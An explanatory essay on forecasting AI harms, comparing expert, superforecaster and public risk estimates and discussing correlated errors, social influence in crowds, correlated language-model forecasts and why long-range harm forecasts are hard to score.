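The ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from May to June 2026, was about risk. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, the median expert 62 percent and the public 35 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

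Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives a rough forecast of 35 percent by 2035, the same chance that the public gave for a period 15 years longer. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

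*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. When the panel began, it also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in the institute's earlier research or similar studies. The institute weighted the public group's answers to represent the United States population.

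Weighting can correct a sample's demographic mix, but not differences in opinion between keen survey-takers and people who would have ignored the invitation. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* describes a related problem. In 2024 researchers asked a nationally representative sample and a Prolific sample questions about AI. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, yet its answers differed substantially from the national sample's. The 35 percent may therefore be noticeably higher or lower than the figure a random sample of Americans would give, and nobody can tell which.

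The experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts. The institute compared forecasts by computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on questions from the first three waves. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts still disagreed a great deal. Similarly, in the earlier studies of everyday estimates, people varied more within demographic groups than between them. Recruiting from more professions would probably not have changed the experts' median much.

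The outcome in 2050 will be weak evidence of which group forecasts better, because a single question can make either group look far superior. If the event happens, the public's 35 percent forecast will have a Brier score of 0.42 and the superforecasters' 70 percent forecast will have 0.09 (lower is better). If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.12 and 0.49.

One forecast from the same wave will resolve much sooner. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI that they had lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime. The median expert expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. But the total includes crimes that did not involve AI, so an accurate forecast would be only weak evidence of skill at predicting AI harm.

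### Different thresholds for catastrophe

The risks appear greater in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. Its 272 experts, mostly men and mostly from Europe or North America, considered 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The average probability they gave to catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks.

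| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% |
| Use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the other panel's. In the 2050 forecast, experts gave a one-in-four chance that the harmful event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. Combined with their 62 percent forecast for the event itself, that implies about a 16 percent chance by 2031. That event could have any AI cause and need only kill 50 people, yet the other group of experts gave a higher probability, 21.5 percent, to a catastrophe from a single risk over slightly less time.

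Differences in the definitions probably explain much of this. Both studies used a threshold of $100 billion for financial damage, but the longitudinal panel asked about a single event, while the Delphi study allowed losses to build up gradually, for instance through years of fraud or unemployment. The Delphi definition also included a collapse of privacy or democratic norms, even without deaths or financial losses. An expert who worries about any of these has a reason to give a higher probability in the Delphi study than in the longitudinal panel.

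The way researchers combined the answers also matters, because the Delphi figures are means and the longitudinal panel's are medians. If nine experts say 10 percent and one says 90 percent, the mean is 18 percent and the median is 10 percent. A few very worried experts can therefore raise the Delphi figures considerably.

The panels also had different members. The longitudinal panel included economists and technical staff at AI companies. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi panel included risk managers at large companies, staff of government AI safety institutes, academics and policymakers. Some of them had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. Members rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that concern them most. People who specialise in the same risk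 also often know the same people.

Adding the 24 probabilities together would be a mistake because the risks overlap, and one disaster could count under several headings. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both of the first two rows in the table. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent, but that calculation does not apply to overlapping risks. The panel did not estimate the combined probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring one.

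The longitudinal panel also considered a much higher threshold, an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. "Experts fear an AI catastrophe by 2030" could therefore refer to a probability of more than 20 percent or less than 0.1 percent, depending on how "catastrophe" is defined.

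Laypeople were less worried than the experts who answered the same question. The public's 35 percent is higher than the Delphi panel's 21.5 percent, but the two figures aren't comparable because no lay crowd answered the Delphi questions.

### Seventy-one statements about AI

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them also in Germany. Both groups rated short statements about the future, such as "AI creates many jobs", drawn from the same set of 71. Each person rated 15 statements on several six-point scales, and the researchers converted the ratings to a range from −100 to 100.

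| Average rating | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will happen within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Risk to me personally | 19 | 35 |
| Usefulness | 15 | −5 |
| Positive or negative overall | −4 | −20 |

The public expected less to happen but saw more risk in it. The spring 2026 survey of the American public had a similar result. The public expected slower progress than experts and superforecasters did, yet only 42 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters.

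The averages don't show how the groups differed on individual statements. The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI will destroy humanity, that humans will no longer be able to control it, and that it will make people lonely. The experts thought it more likely that AI will improve health, that it will become humorous, and that it will prefer certain groups of people, the kind of harm Amsterdam's welfare model caused.

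The ratings are not probabilities, so a rating of 25 does not mean a 25 percent chance, and two people who both expect a 30 percent chance might choose different ratings. Respondents also answered quickly. The typical member of the public took just under ten minutes for the whole survey, or less than eight seconds per rating, and the experts were no slower.

Members of the public who rated the statements as riskier also tended to rate them as less useful, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts. Many laypeople may have been expressing one general feeling about AI in answer to several questions. If so, their ratings contain less information about particular harms than the number of questions suggests.

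### Why there is no simple correction for lay bias

If laypeople always overestimated AI harms, or always underestimated them, an organiser could adjust their answers. But these two surveys point in different directions:

| Harm | Period | Group with the higher estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Experts |
| AI prefers certain groups of people | Ten years | Experts |
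| Humans can no longer control AI | Ten years | Public |
| AI destroys humanity | Ten years | Public |

The way people use rating scales may explain part of this. In the German survey, the public's average ratings varied much less across statements than the experts' did. People who are unsure often choose a rating near the middle, and averaging the ratings of people who disagree also gives a middling result. A group with middling averages will seem alarmist about harms experts consider very unlikely and complacent about harms they consider almost certain.

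That can't explain the forecasts for 2050, because the public's 35 percent is further from the middle of the scale than the experts' 62 percent. Different expectations of progress are a more plausible explanation. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress by 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, so beliefs about progress can greatly change a harm forecast. People who expect weaker AI have reason to expect fewer large accidents, even if they dislike the technology more.

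If this is the main reason for the gap, the public's 35 percent is probably too low, since AI has so far advanced faster than the public expected. Researchers could test this explanation by asking all three groups to assume the same rate of progress and checking whether the gap narrows.

Neither experts nor superforecasters are reliably the more pessimistic group. In the 2022 tournament, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9 percent. In 2026, superforecasters gave the higher probability for a much smaller event involving AI.

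### How wording changes the answers

The tournament's organisers also asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent when people were asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds and shown examples of other probabilities. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave extinction by 2100 a 1 percent chance, so the public appears more worried than superforecasters when answering in percentages and hardly worried when answering in odds.

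The two versions differed in more than one way, so it is unclear what caused the change. People who answer in percentages may rarely think of going below 1%, which makes very small probabilities hard to express. Odds make this easy, but examples of rare events may also prompt people to give similarly small numbers. Either median could be closer to the truth.

The effect is probably much smaller for more likely harms, because someone who thinks a welfare algorithm has a 30 percent chance of discriminating can easily say so in either format. An organiser could test for the effect by giving each format to a random half of the crowd. If the two medians were far apart, neither would deserve much trust.

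Experts' answers also varied with the question. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity, but eighth when the researchers asked the experts which three risks most concerned them. This may be partly because all the experts answered the second question, while only those with relevant knowledge rated the severity of each risk. When the experts assumed that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, their probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent. The researchers deliberately kept that description brief, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

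Researchers can misread the answers too. One question in the longitudinal panel's first wave asked people to predict what other panellists would later conclude about AI progress, rather than what they themselves expected. After a reader pointed out that the report had presented the answers incorrectly, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the results.

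Taking the median keeps a few extreme answers from distorting a forecast, but it doesn't help when a badly worded question pushes everyone's answers in the same direction.

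## When forecasters share the same sources

Forecasters in a crowd can all err in the same direction because they answer the same badly worded question, read the same news, work in the same field, talk to one another or consult the same AI model. Deloitte, the data protection officer and the Personal Data Commission all approved Amsterdam's Smart Check model. If all three relied on the city's own account of the model, their approvals together provided little more evidence than one would have.

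### Counting independent forecasters

Suppose n people forecast the same quantity. Each person's error has a variance of σ², and the average correlation between two people's errors is ρ. The variance of the crowd's average error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n, so it keeps falling as the crowd grows. To find out how many independent people would do as well as a correlated crowd, set the expression above equal to σ²/m and solve for m. The answer is the effective number of independent forecasters:

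n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) credits this result to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. The table applies it to crowds of different sizes.

| Average correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
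| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 people count as about 3.3 independent forecasters, and recruiting a million more would hardly change that. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count as about 5.3, so they make a better crowd than the thousand if everyone is equally accurate.

Experts and laypeople usually aren't equally accurate. Suppose ten experts typically miss by 10 points each, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they have similar training. Their average will typically miss by 7.4 points. Suppose also that a thousand laypeople typically miss by 20 points each. Their average will typically miss by 6.4 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.1, but by 11 points if the correlation is 0.3. An organiser who doesn't know the correlations can't tell which group to ask.

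The formula covers only random error. If all 1,000 laypeople also tend to guess 15 points too high, their average will be about 15 points too high, even if their errors are otherwise independent. A low correlation between their errors is not evidence that the crowd is unbiased, because calculating the correlation involves subtracting each person's average error first.

Combining forecasts helps less when they are correlated, as they often are in epidemic forecasting. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the typical epidemic model had an error 13 percent lower than a simple baseline. Combining the models lowered the error by 34 percent, only slightly more than the 33 percent achieved by the best single model. In one cluster of 14 models, the average correlation was 0.86, so they were equivalent to about 1.1 independent models. Combining models was still useful because nobody could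 be sure in advance which one would do best.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Forecasters can lose their independence by seeing one another's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this with 144 students in Zurich. The students estimated six facts, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. The researchers paid for accuracy, so the students had no reason to agree for the sake of it.

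When students could see other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. An official who consulted such a group after the fifth round would have found a narrow range of confident answers, with the truth often towards its edge.

The paper's title overstates the damage. By the diversity prediction theorem, if a crowd's estimates become less varied and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen. So the students learned from one another. The main loss was that outsiders could no longer see how much the students had disagreed at first.

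The result also depends on how the researchers combined the answers. Many students got the order of magnitude wrong, and a few very high guesses pulled the ordinary average far above the truth. Switzerland had 198 murders, but the students' first guesses averaged 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which is less affected by very high guesses. It was 174 for this question. But the average shown to some students was the ordinary one. On all six questions the ordinary average was too high and the geometric mean was too low, so students who moved towards the average they saw could bring the geometric mean closer to the truth by accident. This may partly explain why the combined error fell slightly.

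Later experiments suggest that the effect of exchanging estimates depends on who influences whom. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports an experiment in which people answered questions such as how many gumballs were in a jar, saw some of the other answers and revised their own. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate. When one person was much better connected than the rest, the average was as likely to get worse as to get better, depending on that person's guess.

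The equal networks improved because the more accurate people changed their answers less. Suppose two people guess 30 and 70, and the truth is 35. If both move to the midpoint, their average stays at 50. If only the second person moves there, the average falls to 40, which is closer to the truth.

This does not always happen. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed four earlier experiments and then ran a new one with 4,000 online workers in groups of 20. Half of the new groups exchanged only numbers over several rounds, while the other half talked in a chatroom for three minutes. The table shows how often the group's average became more accurate.

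| Experiments | Exchanging numbers | Discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier experiments | 61% | 55% |
| New experiment | 45% | 54% |

Only the 61 percent figure is clearly different from chance. The pattern of first guesses was a better guide to whether discussion would help. Suppose ten people forecast what percentage of flagged claims will be legitimate. Nine say 10 and one says 90, so their average is 18. If the true figure is 12, nine of the ten are on the same side of the average as the truth, and discussion will probably move the average closer to the truth. If the true figure is 30, only the person who said 90 is on the same side as the truth, and discussion will probably make the average worse.

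In the new experiment, discussion improved the average in 69 percent of groups where most people started on the side of the truth, and in 40 percent of groups where most started on the other side. Becker and colleagues think this is because discussion lets a few people dominate. A group was more likely to improve if its most talkative member had started on the side of the truth, but talkative people were no more accurate than anyone else.

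Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed experiments with 2,885 people and likewise found that the effect of social influence depends jointly on the shape of the network and the pattern of first guesses. An earlier simulation study, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), concluded that whether social influence helps or harms a crowd depends on how varied and accurate the group is at the start.

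### What happens in a Delphi panel

In the Delphi method, panelists share anonymous answers and written reasons over several rounds, which falls somewhere between exchanging only numbers and holding a discussion. No one can dominate by talking the most, although one persuasive argument could still move the whole panel.

The evidence on exchanging numbers does not show that extra rounds make a panel more accurate. Sharing written reasons may help more. Becker describes a 2018 experiment in which small groups that talked gave better estimates than large crowds of independent people, and sharing arguments seemed to be an important part of the discussion. But in a 1973 experiment, spoken discussion led to improvement and written feedback did not. It is hard to say which experiment a Delphi panel on AI harms more closely resembles.

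Panelists often agree more at the end than at the start, as the students in Zurich did by the fifth round. When 50 panelists reach similar forecasts after reading one another's answers, their agreement is weaker evidence than 50 independent forecasts would be, though readers may take it as a sign that the experts have found the right answer. If organisers also publish the first-round answers, readers can see how much of the agreement existed before the exchange, and researchers can later check which round came closer to the outcome.

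### News, employers and friends

People who never see one another's forecasts can still make the same errors. Most of the public learns about AI harms from the news. A widely reported deepfake fraud is easy to remember, but few people outside Turkey would have heard that changes to Google's search algorithms had cut traffic to independent news outlets there. A crowd balanced by age, sex and ethnicity could still overestimate harms like the fraud and underestimate harms like the lost traffic, because everyone in it had seen the same stories.

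News coverage can also make people too relaxed. Someone who has read about overhyped AI for decades has a reason to discount the latest predictions, which may be why the public has expected slower progress than experts have. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the correlation between people's forecasts of AI harms comes from the news.

Experts know more, but they may learn from the same courses, conferences and employers, and from one another. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many regard an AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38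 percent.

The meetups may have made the experts more worried, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to attend. Either way, the experts' errors would be correlated, so adding more experts from the same circles would do little to improve the average. Superforecasters may also share a bias. They built their records mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics, and they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics even more than the experts did.

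The tournament's organisers may have added another common influence through their background material, which listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI. Four of the seven were 5 percent, and a list like this can draw people's answers towards the same figure. But the experts and superforecasters had the same material and their forecasts still ended far apart, so the list can't explain the gap between them.

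Shared information is often worth having even though it makes errors more correlated. In the invented example, the ten experts' average missed by 7.4 points. Ten laypeople whose errors had a correlation of 0.1 would miss by 8.7 points, because their individual errors are twice as large. Withholding good evidence from forecasters would make them more independent but probably less accurate. An organiser who can only recruit a few people has more to gain from informing them than from making their errors less correlated.

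### The same AI models

Experts and the public can now share a source by asking the same AI models. This has already affected research on lay crowds. Kieslich and colleagues had participants write stories about chatbots, and lost 14 of them after asking whether a language model had done the writing.

Copying by a minority of forecasters can remove much of the benefit of a large crowd. If a fifth of a crowd of 1,000 people copied one model's forecast and everyone else forecast independently, the crowd's average would be about as accurate as the average of 25 independent people. If half copied it, the average would be about as accurate as that of only four. These figures assume that the model's errors are as large as a typical person's. The median would be less sensitive to a minority of copiers.

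Using different models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. This happened more often with more accurate models and with models from the same developer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By Kish's formula, three models with that correlation count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, although Spiro gives a figure of 1.3. Spiro concludes that the models are in effect a single forecaster with some added noise.

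A correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors does not prove that they reason alike, because every model's error includes the same outcome. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction. If half of all events happen, and two people independently choose probabilities at random with an average of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. Averaging the three models would still have done little to improve their scores.

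Spiro also compares the correlation of 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, citing earlier research. But in Keck and Tang's football experiment, people who used the same way of thinking had correlations of about 0.8. The models' shared bias is more informative. All three overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and combining their forecasts would not remove this bias.

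In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic compared the models' probabilities directly, which avoids the problem of the shared outcome. They used five newer models and 113 questions from a 2025 tournament. Most of the leading models gave very similar forecasts. They then tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models.

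The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where 0 means always answering 50 percent and 100 is perfect. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since each could largely replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same questions and gave no margins of error, so Grok 4's contribution may be partly due to luck.

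Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested 15 models on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Douven used a statistical procedure to set each model's weight from 160 earlier questions, then tested the procedure on 94 later ones. Models whose errors were more independent tended to get more weight (a correlation of 0.48), while a model's individual accuracy was almost unrelated to its weight (−0.08). With only 15 models, even the larger correlation could be due to chance.

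The weighted combination had a Brier score of 0.241, much better than the simple average's 0.313. The simple average of these 15 models did worse than always answering 50 percent, which would have scored 0.25. AI forecasting systems normally search the internet, but these models could not. For human crowds, Douven cites research in which groups with less correlated probability judgements were more accurate, even after the researchers accounted for members' individual accuracy.

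It is unclear how far AI models have made human forecasters more alike. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts just before the launch with those from February 2023 onwards. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes, which explained most of the shift. The remaining effect was small and not statistically significant.

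The study would have had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also covers a period when few people had used such models for long. Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy the models, because the crowd was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about AI harms today may rely on it far more than those forecasters did.

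Copying may also be hard to detect because people and models already share some errors. Before ChatGPT, Metaculus forecasters and the three models tended to overestimate the same kinds of events. On technology questions, both groups overestimated the chance of a yes by about 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a forecaster who asks a model for a second opinion may get an answer with the same mistake. However, the pattern is based on only five topics, and it disappeared in the small set of later questions.

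### Whether mixed groups copy less

Demographic diversity may improve forecasts even if people from different backgrounds know the same things, because people may be slower to copy those who seem different from them. Levine and colleagues tested this in 2014, in the market experiment where ethnically mixed groups of traders priced properties more accurately than uniform groups. They gave participants the information needed to value the assets and checked how well each person could do it alone. Before trading, the participants sat together in a room where they could see who else was in their market.

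Levine and colleagues think the mixed groups did better because traders in uniform markets put too much trust in the prices others were willing to pay. Differences in individual skill did not explain the mixed groups' advantage.

*Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* gives two possible reasons for such results. People who can see that a group is mixed may expect disagreement and check their own information more carefully. They may also feel less pressure to agree in a mixed group, because they assume that people like themselves are usually right or ought to agree with them. *Hidden figures* (Peters, 2021) describes research in which white jurors in racially mixed groups raised more facts about a case and made fewer errors than those in all-white groups.

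In another experiment, three members of the same fraternity or sorority discussed a murder mystery before a fourth person joined them. Groups were more likely to identify the culprit when the newcomer came from a different fraternity or sorority, but they were less confident in their answers. The students in Zurich, by contrast, grew more confident without becoming much more accurate as a group. Organisers may therefore be wrong to judge a discussion by how sure its members feel at the end.

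Most of these experiments were small, and it is hard to rule out that people from different backgrounds also thought differently. Distrust can also be harmful. Peters cites research on 97 diverse teams whose members relied on stereotypes about who was competent, which gave the wrong people too much influence and made the teams perform worse. According to *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity*, reviews of many studies usually find that demographic diversity has little or no overall effect on group performance.

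Variety of opinion can even encourage copying. Navajas, Armand and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, asked 650 students in Buenos Aires to estimate the prices of eight paintings, discuss four of them in groups of five and then revise their answers. Groups converged more when their first estimates varied more. This may be sensible, since disagreement suggests that others have information of their own, whereas people who all agree may share a source. The study did not vary the groups' demographic make-up, so it doesn't contradict the market experiment. But it means an organiser can't assume that people who disagree at the start will remain independent.

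Philosophers have used computer simulations to separate the effect of copying from differences in knowledge. In one set of simulations, each agent repeatedly chooses between two options without knowing which is better, and learns from its own results and its neighbours'. If the better option gives a run of poor results by chance, agents who trust one another too much may all abandon it, so nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. The researchers represented diversity as lower trust between groups in some simulations and as weaker pressure to conform in others, and both could improve the group's performance, but only under some conditions.

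The simulated agents were identical in skill and way of thinking, which no experiment with people can guarantee. They could also keep collecting evidence by trying the options again. Forecasters of AI harms can seldom do this because many of the outcomes occur years later, so they may gain less from delaying agreement.

Any benefit from reduced copying also requires people to interact, so it cannot help a survey in which everyone answers alone. An anonymous Delphi panel hides the differences that would make members more cautious. Peters argues that scientific groups may do best when members know that the group is diverse but not who belongs to which category. A Delphi organiser could do this by describing the panel's overall make-up and keeping the answers anonymous. No one has tested whether such a description would make panelists less inclined to copy one another.

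## Why forecasts of AI harm are hard to check

A crowd may agree because its members are right or because they have all made the same mistake, and the only way to tell is to compare their forecasts with what happened. Forecasters who see the comparison can correct their mistakes, and organisers learn whose forecasts to trust.

Even one year's error rate can help people forecast an AI system's later errors, but few systems produce such figures. Anyone who saw that the British housing benefit tool's 2022–23 error rate was far higher than the pilot had implied could have made a better-informed forecast for the following year without knowing how the tool worked.

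### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman often studied how intuitive judgement fails, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition works. They expected to disagree when they co-wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that certain signs reliably precede certain outcomes, and people must have enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those signs. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback must be immediate and accurate.

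Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Sick infants show early signs, nurses see many infants, and blood tests soon show whether a nurse's suspicion was right. Some nurses could detect life-threatening infections before the tests came back positive. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

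Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. They also cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, in which experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute the experts' failure to the difficulty of the task, because history is too complex for anyone to predict far ahead. If distant AI harms are similarly hard to predict, changing who makes the forecasts won't help much.

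*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an insurance report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), gives a reason to doubt that AI harms follow a regular pattern. Insurers usually set prices from past losses. But the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so pricing models built on past losses lag behind the systems in use. The worst incidents have also become more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

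Some harms recur in much the same form. Before Amsterdam launched Smart Check, governments in several places had already wrongly accused benefit claimants with the help of automated systems, so someone who had studied those cases had good reason to expect problems with Smart Check.

Even where harms are regular, most people get feedback on only part of the problem:

| Person | What they can learn quickly | What they seldom learn |
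| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit claimant | What a stopped payment does to a household | How many other people the model wrongly flags |
| Fraud investigator | Whether a flagged claim was legitimate | Whether the unflagged claims were |
| Model developer | How often the model errs on test data | What happens to people after an error |
| AI risk researcher | What other researchers expect | Whether their long-range forecasts come true |

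Kahneman and Klein consider it normal for professionals to be skilled at some parts of their work and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at spotting fraud. A security specialist who sees AI-assisted attacks every week might likewise forecast those attacks well but be no better than anyone else at forecasting loneliness or unemployment. Whether experts beat a lay crowd may therefore depend on which harm they are forecasting.

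Forecasters' confidence is a poor guide to their skill. People tend to feel sure when their evidence is consistent, even if it is weak or repetitive. Ten news stories based on one press release can make a forecaster more confident without making the forecast more accurate.

### Late outcomes and rare events

Many harm forecasts resolve too late for anyone to learn much from them. Three years after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, most of its questions still had no known outcome. People who forecast the harms of 2050 may have retired by then. Short trials don't solve the problem. Amsterdam ended its live pilot of Smart Check within months, too soon to show whether people it wrongly flagged would fall into lasting debt.

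Rare harms teach slowly even when the outcomes come quickly. Suppose that a certain harm occurs in 1 percent of AI systems. One forecaster gives every system a 1 percent chance of causing it, and another gives 3 percent. The second expects three times as much harm, which could decide whether a regulator acts, but their Brier scores are very close:

| Outcome for one system | Score for 1% | Score for 3% | Advantage of the 1% forecast |
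| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No harm | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| Harm | 0.9801 | 0.9409 | −0.0392 |

Since 99 percent of the systems cause no harm, the average advantage of the better forecast is

0.99 × 0.0008 − 0.01 × 0.0392 = 0.0004

The advantage also varies from one question to the next. Its standard deviation is 0.04 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.004, ten times the average. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average advantage is 0.004/√n. For the average to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck, n has to be

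(2 × 0.004 / 0.0004)² = 400

About four harms should occur among those 400 questions. If nine or more occurred by chance, the worse forecaster would get the better score. By the same method, an organiser would need only about 84 questions to distinguish a forecast of 30 percent from one of 50 percent when the true rate is 30 percent.

A short test can easily favour the less accurate forecaster. Suppose one forecaster says that 1 percent of systems will cause harm, another says 3 percent, and the true rate is 3 percent. There is a 54 percent chance that none of 20 systems will cause harm. In that case, the forecaster who said 1 percent would score better than the one who said 3 percent, and someone who said zero would score best.

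The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three providers of AI models, so one defect could cause harm in many systems at once. Kish's formula applies to questions as well as people. If the outcomes of 400 questions had an average correlation of 0.05, they would provide about as much evidence as 19 independent questions.

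An organiser can learn faster by asking forecasters about frequent events. For example, a tool that checks thousands of benefit claims produces enough outcomes in a year to measure its error rate closely. Near misses may also be frequent enough to score forecasts of them, but skill at forecasting near misses is useful only if it carries over to forecasting the harm itself.

### Warnings that change the outcome

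Forecasters can score worse because their warning worked. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance that a new benefit model will discriminate. The developers respond by correcting the training data, which cuts the risk to 10 percent. If the model then does not discriminate, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.36, where lower is better. Someone who never saw a problem and said 10 percent from the start scores 0.01.

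Something similar could have happened in Amsterdam, where Smart Check's bias changed direction after the developers reweighted the training data. A forecaster who had predicted bias against foreigners in the live pilot would have been wrong, even though the original model had that bias.

Predictions can cause the events they describe. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them, and their illness seemed to confirm his skill. In a milder way, a fraud model could seem more accurate than it is if investigators look hardest for errors in the claims it flags and so find more there.

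One remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one for a system launched as it is and one for the same system with stronger safeguards. Saeri and colleagues used a similar pair of scenarios in their Delphi study. But only one of the two scenarios can happen, so the forecast for the other can't be tested. Developers are also more likely to act on convincing warnings, so the warnings left to test may be the weaker ones. Launching the unchanged system in some randomly chosen offices would test the forecasts fairly, but it would expose people to a harm that forecasters expect.

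Safeguards may also reduce a harm without stopping it from growing. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users sought support.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
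| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

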